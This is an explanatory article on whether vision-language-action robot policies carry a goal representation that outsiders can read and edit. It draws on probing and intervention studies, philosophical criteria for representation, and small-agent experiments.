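# Whether learned robot policies carry a readable goal through perception, planning and action

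## How an instruction becomes movement in current robot policies

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and train it further on recorded demonstrations of a robot at work. In an example from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a VLA is told to put the alphabet soup in the basket and does so, just as in its demonstrations.

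The policy could have succeeded in at least two ways. It may have used the instruction to find the soup and the basket in the camera image, then moved the arm to each in turn. Or it may have repeated a movement it had learned for this scene, which happened to end where the basket stood. These two possibilities look the same on video unless something is moved. When Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor, as the second explanation would predict.

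The object or outcome an instruction names (the instructed target) can differ from the one the robot moves towards (the pursued target), and a success rate does not distinguish between them. The general question is whether anything inside the network represents the goal, and whether an outsider could read it. A supervisor would want to read it before the arm moves, because a wrong movement may already have caused serious harm by the time anyone sees it. Engineers can inspect the kinematics and control model of a conventional robot. With a VLA, as Grant and colleagues point out, there is no principled way to find out why it failed except to watch what it does.

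Researchers looking for a readable goal inspect the policy's latents, which are vectors of internal activations, here mostly those that one part of the network passes to the next. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable, such as the name of the target object, from latents. An intervention changes the latents while the policy runs, so that the researcher can see how the movement changes. Researchers need to know what passes between the parts to decide where to apply either method.

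### From words and pixels to a chunk of actions

Pi-0.5 (often written π0.5), a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, receives the soup instruction along with camera images. A vision encoder cuts each image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A tokenizer splits the instruction into words and pieces of words and looks up a vector for each. The rest of the network processes all these vectors, called tokens, as one list. Typically about a dozen come from the instruction and several hundred from the images.

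The list goes into the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside the VLA. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that pi-0.5 has 400 million parameters in its vision encoder, 2.6 billion in its language model, and 300 million in its action decoder, the module that turns the backbone's vectors into motor commands.

The backbone mixes the tokens by attention. In each layer, token i has a query vector qᵢ, and every token j that it can draw on has a key kⱼ and a value uⱼ. The layer scores each pair by the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ and converts the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one. It then adds a transformed version of the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼuⱼ to token i's running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. After some layers, the vector that began as the word "soup" can contain information about the patches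 where the soup is visible, and the vectors of those patches can contain the information that the instruction mentioned soup, although the computation doesn't guarantee either.

The mixed vectors, labeled o, then condition the action decoder, meaning that the decoder computes its output from them. Wulff and Cangelosi stress that in the two models they study, the decoder has no other access to the images or the instruction. If o lacks information about the soup, the decoder cannot get it elsewhere.

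Most current action decoders produce movements by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible action sequence in a few steps. Training takes a demonstrated sequence x₁ and a sample of Gaussian noise x₀ of the same shape, draws a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

As t grows, the blend travels in a straight line from noise to demonstration, and its velocity along the line is always x₁ − x₀. The decoder, written v, has to predict that velocity from the blend, the time and the backbone's vectors. Training minimises the average of

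‖v(xₜ, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

At run time the decoder has no demonstration, so it starts from pure noise, predicts a velocity, moves the action sequence a small way along it, and repeats. According to Grant and colleagues, pi-0.5 takes ten of these steps, each correcting a block of 50 actions at once. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

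The training loss contains no term for a goal. It falls whenever the decoder predicts the demonstrator's movement better, no matter which part of o the decoder uses. If the demonstrations always paired a certain table layout with the soup task, the image tokens could be enough to predict the movement, and the word "soup" could be present in o without affecting the arm.

An action chunk is a block of actions that a policy outputs at once. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, then the policy computes a new one from new camera images and the same instruction. Chunks can be short. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning of GR00T N1.7, an open VLA from NVIDIA, for a simulated humanoid. Each chunk has eight steps of 29 channels (seven for each arm, six for each hand and three for the waist), or 232 numbers in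 total. The demonstrations run at 20 steps per second, so a chunk covers 0.4 seconds, and a monitor that reads the goal before every chunk would have to finish reading at least that often.

The same fine-tuning kept the backbone frozen and trained only the action side, on 1,000 demonstrations for each of 24 tasks. So for a given image and instruction, the backbone produced the same vectors before and after training, and only the way the action side used them changed. Finding a representation of the soup in those vectors would show that the pretrained model encodes soup, but not by itself that the robot's new skill depends on that representation.

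### The benchmark behind most of the numbers

Most experiments on this question run in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. Grant and colleagues describe four suites of ten tasks each. The Goal suite sets different goals in one shared scene, the Object suite has the robot pick up and place varied objects, and the Spatial suite tests spatial relations and placement. LIBERO-10, which some papers call Long, mixes all of these in longer tasks. The simulator checks the final state and scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

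Policies do well on the benchmark after fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues cite 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an open seven-billion-parameter model. In their own baseline runs, pi-0.5 reached between 86.0% and 93.2%, depending on the suite.

LIBERO's suites differ in how much a policy can infer about the task from the image alone. When ten instructions share one scene, a policy has to use the words to do better than guessing, but when the layout differs from task to task, it may not need them. Wulff and Cangelosi add that LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, and that its constrained layouts may let the images make up for unclear words. They think the benchmark therefore understates how sensitive these policies are to language.

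### Where the backbone meets the action decoder

The interface is where one module's latents enter another module. Its design varies widely, and where an outsider could look for the goal depends on that design.

GR00T N1.7 uses cross-attention. The backbone computes its embeddings of the images and the instruction, and the decoder then draws on them: the queries come from the action tokens, the keys and values from the backbone. NVIDIA's earlier model had the same arrangement, as 

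NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) describes the decoder. In N1.7, the decoder has 32 layers that alternate between cross-attention and self-attention. A mask hides the instruction tokens from most of these layers, and Wulff and Cangelosi report that by default the decoder attends to the tokens only at every fourth layer. This makes the decoder easier to inspect, because language can enter it at only a few layers.

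In pi-0.5, the decoder runs alongside the backbone and shares its attention, so the action tokens draw on the backbone's image and instruction tokens at all 18 layers rather than through a single handover. A goal could reach the action tokens at an early layer, at a late layer, or a little at each layer. SmolVLA, a small open model with 450 million parameters, falls between pi-0.5 and a single-handover design because its decoder layers alternate between attention to the backbone and attention among the action tokens.

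OpenVLA-OFT processes action positions in the same 32 layers as the images and words, with no separate decoder stream. A small network at the end converts the result into eight actions of seven numbers each, without noise or repeated steps. Because the goal and the motor computation share layers, an inspector cannot separate them by module.

Other designs pass very little information from one model to the other. *OPENHELIX* (Cui, Ding et al., 2025) surveys systems that join a large, slow model to a small, fast one. They are split this way for speed. A 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, an early VLA, ran at one to three cycles per second, while a small conventional policy manages about 50. In LCB, the first of these designs, the large model produces one learned action token, and the token's final-layer vector goes to the fast policy as a "high-level latent goal". This is the most inviting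 target for an outsider looking for a readable goal, because it is a single vector that the designers describe as the goal. Whether the vector fits that description still has to be tested.

The fast policy in LCB also receives its own camera image and a point cloud, so the token could encode only "soup" and the fast policy could locate the soup on the table. In GR00T N1.7 the decoder receives the robot's joint state but no images of its own, so the soup's position has to come through the interface too. A probe that finds only the object's name could therefore have found everything the token encodes about the soup in LCB, but in GR00T N1.7 it would have missed the position.

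World-action models predict future camera frames as well as robot actions. GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented on 9 November 2026, predicts both together with one diffusion transformer, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) lists the inputs as recent camera frames, the instruction and the robot's state, and adds that small robot-specific modules turn the shared plan into motor commands. A person could in principle watch the predicted frames before the arm moves, but it is a separate question whether the frames and the commands rest on the same goal.

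| System | Published size | What the action side receives | How actions come out | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 3 billion in all | Backbone embeddings, through cross-attention | Flow matching | Wulff and Cangelosi |
| pi-0.5 | Backbone 3 billion, decoder 300 million | Backbone tokens at every layer, through shared attention | Flow matching, 50 actions | Grant and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | No separate stream; a small head on the backbone | Direct regression, 8 actions | Grant and colleagues |
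| LCB | Backbone 7 billion | One learned action token, plus its own camera input | Diffusion policy | Cui and colleagues |
| GR00T 2 | – | Frames, instruction and robot state in one model | Diffusion, together with future frames | 易 |

### What "planner" means

People often call the backbone of these systems a planner, a term that describes its role without specifying what its vectors contain.

Sources describe the output of GR00T N1.7's backbone differently. NVIDIA's release post (2026) attributes task decomposition and multi-step reasoning to the backbone and calls its output "high-level action tokens", which suggests a plan. Wulff and Cangelosi describe the same vectors as visuolinguistic embeddings of the observation, which sounds more like an annotated picture. Neither description is evidence that the vectors contain a subtask such as "grasp the soup".

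Some systems write the subtask in words. The large model in LCB generates a sentence about the action along with its action token, but only the token's vector goes to the fast policy. A supervisor can read the sentence, but it doesn't drive the arm and may disagree with the vector that does. LCB's training pushes the vector toward a text embedding of the instruction. Cui and colleagues object that this limits the system to the kinds of instruction its fast policy was trained on, which defeats the purpose of attaching a large model.

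For long jobs, NVIDIA pairs GR00T 2 with a separate reasoning model that splits the job into steps, checks progress and chooses what comes next, while GR00T 2 carries out the movements. The reasoning model can also mark on the camera image where to grasp an object and where to put it down, which is about as readable as an interface gets. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports that such marks raised success on short transfer tasks from 40% to 92% on one robot arm and from 30% to 70% on a two-handed robot. However, this setup is slow. In a waste-sorting test, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

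Readable high-level steps don't show whether the policy that carries them out has a readable goal. The policy that receives "pick up the soup" is still a neural network, and it may go to where the soup was in training, even if the soup has moved.

### The newest systems

By late 2026 the large developers had not settled on one interface. NVIDIA offers both cross-attention, in GR00T N1.7 from April, and joint prediction, in GR00T 2 from November. It has promised to release the weights of GR00T 2 in December 2026, which outsiders need to probe or change its latents.

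Google DeepMind (2026) uses separate models for planning and movement. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model announced in July, plans tasks lasting several minutes, and separate VLAs handle movement. Developers can query the planning model through Google's public AI Studio, but only early-access partners can use the VLAs, so most outsiders have no access to the network that moves the arm.

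Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has disclosed less about its Helix system. A May 2025 survey by Cui and colleagues lists Helix's fast policy as a transformer with its own camera input, and enters "N/A" for the latent that the slow model passes to the fast one.

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes "agentic robotics", in which general-purpose AI agents bypass the specialised policy and write interpretable code for a robot. Code is much easier to read than a latent, but general models are still slow at direct control. 易 reports that a single inference by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds on a robotics benchmark where it scored 74.8%, compared with about 124 milliseconds for one action prediction by the small version of GR00T 2. At those speeds, learned policies will probably keep handling the fast part of the movement for some time.

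Physical Intelligence has followed pi-0.5 with pi-0.7. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on a world-action model for humanoids, describes pi-0.7 as a steerable generalist model that can combine skills in new ways. Grant and colleagues place it in the same family of flow-matching models with a dedicated action decoder. In their view, no one has yet explored whether pi-0.7's reported abilities come from actually recombining skills or from having memorised more movements.

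## What would count as a goal representation that can be inspected

In machine learning, people often call any internal activation a representation, and every robot policy has many of them in that sense. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for internal states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the stricter sense into three criteria for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

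Harding divides a network at the activations under study into an encoder, which produces them, and a decoder, which turns them into output. A VLA has the same division at its interface, so her criteria carry over easily. They are not quite enough for someone who wants to inspect a goal, though. The training data may tie the goal to one scene or one movement, the two modules may use the same vector differently, and a reading that works in the training scenes may fail elsewhere. With a condition for each of these problems, the list has six entries:

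1. A stated class of readouts can decode the goal from the latent, within a stated error.
2. The latent changes with the goal when the scene and the robot's motion stay the same.
3. The policy uses the latent, so that changing it changes the pursued target.
4. The latent can misrepresent: it can encode soup when the user asked for milk.
5. The module that sends the latent and the module that receives it use it for the same goal.
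6. All of this holds outside the training scenes.

Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. The same caution applies to the longer list. Most real latents will partly meet some of the conditions, so a useful inspection records which ones and how well.

### Why information alone is too little

William Ramsey (2009), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, objects to calling a state a representation just because it responds reliably to something. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, illustrates the objection with the immune system, which responds reliably to infections although nobody would say its job is to represent them. Ramsey calls states that only respond in this way relay switches. To count as a representation, a state has to do something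 in the system that makes it worth describing as one. Ramsey calls the task of specifying what that is the job description challenge.

According to Sprevak, Ramsey thinks that cognitive scientists could redescribe most of their so-called representations as relays and change little else in their work. Ward lists several philosophers, including Sprevak, who find this too hasty. An inspector can usefully apply Ramsey's demand to any proposed goal latent without settling the dispute: calling it a representation should explain something that calling it a relay doesn't. Suppose a unit in the backbone becomes active whenever the instruction contains "soup", which we can explain by calling it a response to the word. Calling it the policy's goal should let the inspector predict something more, such as where the arm will go when someone has moved the soup.

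### Decodable by which readout, and with what error

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of decodability. Let z be the variable of interest, here the goal, and let d measure the distance between two of its values. Let a be the latent at a fixed layer, and let V be a class of readouts γ, each of which maps latents to values of z. The variable is (V, ε)-realised in a if

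inf over γ in V of E[d(γ(a), z)] ≤ ε

This means that the best readout in the class has an average error of at most ε over the situations the process generates. If z is the target's identity, d can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes ε an error rate. If z is the target's location, d and ε can be in centimetres. The paper mostly uses affine readouts, γ(a) = Wa + b, and calls a variable linearly readable when this class suffices.

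The tolerance has to be strict enough to exclude guessing. If soup is the target in 90% of the test episodes, a readout that always outputs "soup" is wrong only 10% of the time, so any latent would pass at ε = 0.1.

The choice of readout class matters even more. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's contextual word embeddings contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Processing cannot add information about the input, and if it loses none, a sufficiently powerful readout can recover anything that could be recovered from the sentence. A VLA receives the instruction as input, so an unrestricted readout could find the goal in the VLA's latents because the readout itself interprets the instruction.

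The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can get. That seems wrong for inspection, which is meant to reveal what the policy has already computed. Harding's suggestion fits better. She recommends probes that plausibly decode the information the way the downstream part of the network does. She proposes linear probes no larger than necessary, but allows that evidence about a particular network could justify dropping either restriction.

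A goal representation can meet every other condition and still not be readable by a linear classifier. Suppose a latent consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1, which are equal when the goal is soup and opposite when it is milk. The action decoder multiplies them to distinguish the two goals, and the policy could use this code without error in every scene. An affine readout followed by a threshold would still classify at most three of the four patterns correctly, while a small non-linear network could classify all four.

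### Separating the goal from the scene and the motion

The neural geometry paper also defines how activations move when only one variable changes. Write c for everything else about the situation, including the layout and the robot's pose. The activation map of the variable is

φ(v; c) = E[a | z = v, everything else = c]

The paper uses this map to study the shapes that variables trace in activation space. An inspector can also use it as a test. For the same c, φ(soup; c) and φ(milk; c) should differ by more than noise. This is simple to check in a simulator, where the inspector records one run, feeds the same frames to the policy under each instruction, and compares the latents.

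If a latent encodes the next second of movement, and the soup and the milk stand at opposite ends of the table, a probe can recover the goal from the latent. Editing it sends the arm elsewhere, and it can fail to match what the user wanted. But when the soup and the milk stand side by side, the first second of the reach is the same for both, so the latent is the same even though the goals differ.

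MolmoBot, an open VLA trained in simulation, has a latent representation of task phase with a related weakness. A classifier can recover the phase (reach, grasp, transport or place) from the model's action decoder with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. When the researchers froze the arm during a reach, the decoded phase shifted toward grasp, and the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. When they froze it during placing, that share fell by 68 points. MolmoBot receives no record of its earlier actions. The researchers suspect that a still arm prompts it to open or close the gripper because arms in the demonstrations stop at those moments.

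Its encoding of contact between gripper and object was more robust. A probe that detected contact with 91.3% accuracy in ordinary runs still performed well above chance when the researchers teleported the object into the gripper early or away from it during a grasp.

### Whether the policy uses the latent

Harding tests whether a network uses a property by removing information about it. Her "ablate" intervention makes all suitable probes less certain about that property while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in a way that fits the missing property, the network was using it. If removing "soup" makes the arm shake, however, the edit has probably damaged something else. Her "modify" intervention pushes the probes toward a chosen value, which allows a stronger test of a robot's goal. After an edit from soup to milk, the arm should go to the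 milk, which would be much stronger evidence than merely missing the soup.

Information can be easy to read at a layer where editing it has no effect. In MolmoBot's backbone, a probe recovers the commanded gripper opening with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20 (R² is the share of variance the probe explains), and the command remains readable at deeper layers. Yet by layer 28, edits designed to flip the command succeed no more often than control edits. The experiment was small, with 32 edits per layer for each version of the test.

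The same could happen to a goal if the network held two copies of it and the action decoder used only one. A probe on the unused copy would correctly identify the object the policy had chosen in every scene, even when that was the wrong object, because both copies come from the same computation. Editing the unused copy would not affect the robot's actions. A monitor could rely on that copy for a while, but further training might change one copy but not the other.

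The direction of the effect also matters. The neural geometry paper distinguishes edits to a policy's representation of its situation from edits to its commands. When the researchers wrote a false wrist angle into MolmoBot's action decoder, the wrist turned the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree written. When they kept the false angle in place at every step, the wrist ended up turning the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times that angle, because the policy was correcting an error that did not exist. An edit to the target's location should therefore draw the arm toward the new location, while an edit to the gripper's supposed position should push the arm the other way. Anyone who mistakes one latent for the other will see a strong effect and misinterpret it.

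### Why the latent must be able to be wrong

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, carrying information is factive, meaning that a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Probes measure statistical information, which allows for error, since a latent can correlate with the goal across a thousand runs and still be wrong on one of them.

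Harding counts an activation as misrepresenting a property if correcting only that activation improves the output in the expected way. If the property isn't represented at all, there is nothing to correct. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself and so doesn't belong in a list of tests for whether something is a representation.

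Whether or not that objection succeeds in philosophy, a supervisor has a practical reason to keep the criterion. Suppose an interface passes the instruction's word vectors to the action decoder unchanged. The goal can be decoded from these vectors and changes with the instruction alone. Replacing "soup" with "milk" redirects the arm, both modules use the words in the same way, and the arrangement works in new kitchens. But the vectors can never misrepresent what the user asked for. If the user asks for soup and the arm goes to the milk, they still encode soup, so a supervisor who reads them cannot detect the error. A good goal latent has to encode the pursued target when it differs from the instructed one, because those are the runs a supervisor needs to catch.

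A goal latent can be wrong in two senses, because it can both record a request and direct the robot's behavior. Ward distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. If a latent encodes milk after a request for soup, it is a false record of the request, but the robot still satisfies it as a directive by fetching the milk. A supervisor has to compare the directive with the request, which requires a second source for the request, such as the original text.

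### Shared use and new scenes

Shared goal semantics here means that the sender and receiver use the latent for the same goal. As an extreme example of failure, suppose faulty labels in the fine-tuning data trained the action decoder to fetch milk whenever the backbone sends its soup vector, and soup whenever it sends its milk vector. The vector still changes with the instruction, steers the arm, can be wrong and behaves the same way in every scene, but a readout trained on the backbone's side will output "soup" while the arm reaches for the milk.

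A severe mismatch between what the backbone sends and what the decoder uses would show up quickly in the success rate, but a partial mismatch is harder to notice. For example, the backbone might send a vector for the kind of object, while the decoder has learned to use only the part of it that correlates with colour. Checking for this requires labels for both what the instruction named and where the arm went, and enough runs in which the two disagree.

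A latent that passes all these tests on the training layouts may still depend on those layouts. If the soup always stood at the back left in training, the backbone's soup vector could lead the decoder to the back left, wherever the soup is. On the training layouts, this latent would meet every condition so far. Swapping in the milk vector would send the arm to the milk's usual place, and an incorrect vector would produce an incorrect reach. But if the soup were moved, the arm would reach for an empty spot. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the policy maps the instruction to the place where the named object stood in training.

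Harding defines representation relative to a task, which she treats as a set of inputs. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The objection has some force for robots, since evidence that a policy represents the goal in LIBERO scenes gives little assurance that it will do so in a real kitchen. Even a more general claim has to specify the conditions it covers, because no policy works everywhere. The inspector can widen the set of inputs to include the changes that matter (moved objects, new pairings of instruction and scene, unfamiliar distractors). The average in the formal definition of decodability must then cover the wider set too.

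### Words, identity, location and movement

If a probe recovers "soup" from a latent, the latent could encode the words of the instruction, the identity of the target, the target's location, or a plan for moving the arm. These are correlated in ordinary runs, but four simple changes separate them.

| What the latent encodes | Reword the instruction | Name another object | Move the target | Start the arm elsewhere |
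|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Identity | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Location | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Movement plan | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The location row applies only if the latent encodes a position in the room, because a position relative to the gripper would also change when the arm starts elsewhere.

One set of vectors can contain more than one of these, at different depths. In MolmoBot, the vectors at the instruction's positions begin as encodings of words. The researchers scored location readouts only on changes within a scene, so that a readout couldn't do well just by recognising the room. By this measure, the target's location was absent from the instruction and final tokens until layer 12 and easiest to read at layers 18 to 21. The image patches contained little of it at any layer. In the action decoder,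 it appeared only from layer 18, with larger error. When scored across scenes, a three-dimensional readout of the backbone explained 75% of the variance in the target's position and 92% of the variance in the gripper's. Someone who probed only layer 5 for the target's location would wrongly conclude that the backbone never computes it.

Of the four, Ward's account favours calling identity and location goals over a movement plan. She argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. Her example is an area of the brain that can produce a grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions. A state that always produces the same behaviour is only a trigger, like a nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes one muscle contract, and calling it a goal adds nothing to the causal explanation. By this standard, a latent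 that produces one fixed trajectory is a trigger, even if the trajectory ends at the soup.

Ward discusses an awkward objection to her own view, which is that everything has several ways of producing its outcome if we divide behaviour finely enough. A heart beating at 80 beats a minute, for example, behaves differently from one beating at 90. One of her two tentative replies is that which differences count depends on the purpose of the explanation. That seems workable for a robot arm. If its trajectory changes to follow a basket moved by five centimetres, that is at least weak evidence of a goal, whereas a millimetre's variation from camera noise is not.

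### The view that no inner goal is needed

Some philosophers would think most of this list misguided. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well. If "it wants the soup" predicts what the robot does on cluttered tables, after someone moves the can and when the first grasp fails, then on this view the robot has that goal in the only sense that matters. It would be a mistake to look for a vector that contains the goal, just as it would be to look for the part of a chess program that wants to win.

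*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses behaviour to measure goal-directedness, which it defines as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has. It infers those capabilities from the model's performance on subtasks. A model that can take careful measurements but doesn't do so when a task calls for them scores low. For a robot, one could first check that it can pick up the soup when nothing else is on the table, then see how often it does so with the milk beside it. If it passes the first test, a failure in the second is more likely to reflect what the robot was pursuing than a problem with its grip.

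A follower of Dennett can accept that any one behavioural test is consistent with several goals, but reply that more varied tests will narrow them down. This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because on either view a supervisor can use a latent that predicts the robot's target before the arm moves. The follower of Dennett can treat that latent as one more source of predictions.

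The two views differ on a policy that reliably fetches the right object in every scene, even though nobody can find a latent that encodes the target. Such a policy would have a goal under Dennett's criterion, but under the six conditions it would not have a goal representation that anyone can inspect. Both conclusions can be correct, and someone judging a policy for use near people may reasonably care about both.

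### The maze network

Small agents are easier to analyze internally than VLAs. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 3.5 million parameters trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

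About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at them and found eleven whose activity tracks the cheese's location. They then replaced the activity of these eleven channels with activity from another maze, and checked whether this changed the most likely action at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the network uses these channels mainly for the cheese's location, though other features of the maze have some effect.

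Setting one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent it to the matching part of the maze, where there was no cheese. This is strong evidence that the network uses the activation to choose where to go, and it is also an artificial case of misrepresentation. But locations far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

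The channels encode where the cheese is, but the network doesn't always go there, so they don't reliably show which target it is pursuing. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. An inspector who read the cheese's location perfectly and took it for the pursued target would therefore have been wrong in more than a quarter of these mazes. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision point predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, without using the network's activations.

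### Craftax and Sokoban

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. Researchers trained a transformer of about five million parameters on it for a billion steps, then looked for a representation of its current goal. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted the next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. Probes on the raw game state were also accurate, because the next sensible step is usually obvious from the situation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

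Those goals were linearly readable by the formal definition, but nothing in the experiment suggested that the agent used them. The comparison with raw input shows why an accurate probe can be uninformative. The researchers did redirect the agent by changing its weights. They fine-tuned copies on new rewards, such as killing only cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copies on the new rewards. The researchers interpreted these weights as supporting goal-specific reflexes, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could be aimed at an arbitrary goal. Weights stay the same from one run to the next, so even a clean set of "cow weights" could not show which of several instructions a robot had received in a given run.

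The evidence for readable plans is more positive in recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Probes can decode where such an agent plans to push the boxes, and editing those plan activations can change its route. The agent searches many moves ahead, working both forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. But every puzzle has the same objective, so researchers can't change the goal and test whether the plan changes too. These results show that a network can form and use a readable plan, but they don't establish whether it represents the goal separately.

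### A language model in a grid world

GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, is closer to a VLA's backbone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The researchers then compared its moves with the optimal ones.

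Linear probes trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations classified 20.3% to 39.1% of squares correctly, depending on grid size. Probes with a small non-linear network classified 69.0% to 74.7% correctly, so an inspector who allowed only linear readouts would have missed most of the map.

The non-linear probes found the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, but they also labelled many other squares as the goal. Only 30% of the squares they labelled as the goal were correct on the smallest grids, and 7% on the largest. The wrong squares tended to be near the true goal, so the probes were better at finding the goal's general area than its exact position. That might be enough to tell which end of a table a robot is heading for, but not which of two adjacent cartons.

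The timing of the inspection also matters. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. Probes found the goal square in 83% of cases before the reasoning and 56% after it, while their success at decoding the next move rose from 40% to 54%. The reasoning seems to replace part of the map with information about the next move, and a robot monitor that reads the activations too late could miss the goal for the same reason.

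More than half of the model's suboptimal moves on the real grid were optimal on the map that the probes recovered. This fits misrepresentation well, since the model appears to act on a false map of the grid. Harding's criterion would require correcting the map inside the network and seeing the move improve, which the study did not do. In behavioural tests on grids with a key that opened nothing, the model was biased toward the key, which could not have been predicted from the decoded goal square alone.

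| Condition | Maze network | Craftax agent | Sokoban agents | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Cheese location, by eye | Yes, no better than from raw input | Plans | Coarsely, with non-linear probes |
| Varies with the goal alone | Cheese moved within one maze | Not shown | Goal never varies | Not isolated |
| Used | Yes, in part | No effect from edits | Yes, for plans | Not tested |
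| Can misrepresent | Yes, after edits | Not shown | Not shown for goals | Suggested by mistakes |
| Same goal for sender and receiver | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Outside training scenes | In part | Not tested | Not tested for goals | Held-out grids |

The row for sender and receiver is empty because each of these agents is a single network, with no interface between separately trained modules. None of the experiments varied a user's request. The cheese, the achievements, the marked squares and the goal square were fixed objectives, so "goal" in these studies mostly means a location or a next step. A VLA has to identify an object from a sentence before it can work out a location from that object, and the experiments on small agents provide no evidence about how it identifies the object.

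## Why a working control loop does not show that the modules share a goal

Most VLAs run in a closed loop, computing each action chunk from new camera images. Such a robot can straighten a crooked approach, and can bring its arm back after someone pushes it aside. These corrections do not show that the policy carries the user's goal, or that its backbone and action decoder agree on it. People may infer both because the robot looks purposeful and they assume the corrections would go wrong without a shared goal.

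The inference fails for the following reasons:

1. A feedback loop reduces error relative to whatever reference it contains. The reference is the value the loop steers towards, such as a position for the gripper.
2. Imitation training constrains only the whole map from images and words to actions, not what any vector inside the network stands for.
3. If the instructed target always stood in the same place in a given training scene, several references produce the same actions there, and so the same training loss.
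4. Successful control in such scenes therefore doesn't determine which reference the policy uses, or whether the backbone and the decoder both carry it.

The feedback loop in a thermostat set to 15°C still works properly when the room's owner wants 20°C. It will even compensate for an open window.

The point about training has exceptions, such as LCB. Unlike the flow-matching loss, LCB's loss also includes a term that constrains the latent at the interface.

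The claim about coincidence is the easiest to challenge, because it depends on the training data. If the demonstrators moved the soup around between recordings, a policy that always reached for one spot would have a high loss. So the argument applies where the target is correlated with some other feature of the scene in the data, and someone judging a finished policy often can't check whether it is.

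### A reach that converges on the wrong place

Suppose a gripper moves along a line and starts at 0 cm. In every training scene, the soup stood at 40 cm. The controller halves its error at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ½(r − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the gripper's position and r is the reference. Someone then moves the soup from 40 cm to 52 cm, but the controller's reference is still 40 cm.

| Step | Gripper (cm) | Distance to remembered place (cm) | Distance to soup (cm) |
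|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 52 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 0.6 | 12.6 |

The control loop works very well. If someone knocks the gripper back by 8 cm after the sixth step, the error rises to 8.6 cm and falls to about half a centimetre within four more steps. But the gripper will still never get closer than 12 cm to the soup. The controller may use the camera at every step to see where the gripper is, but this does not imply that it also gets visual feedback about the soup.

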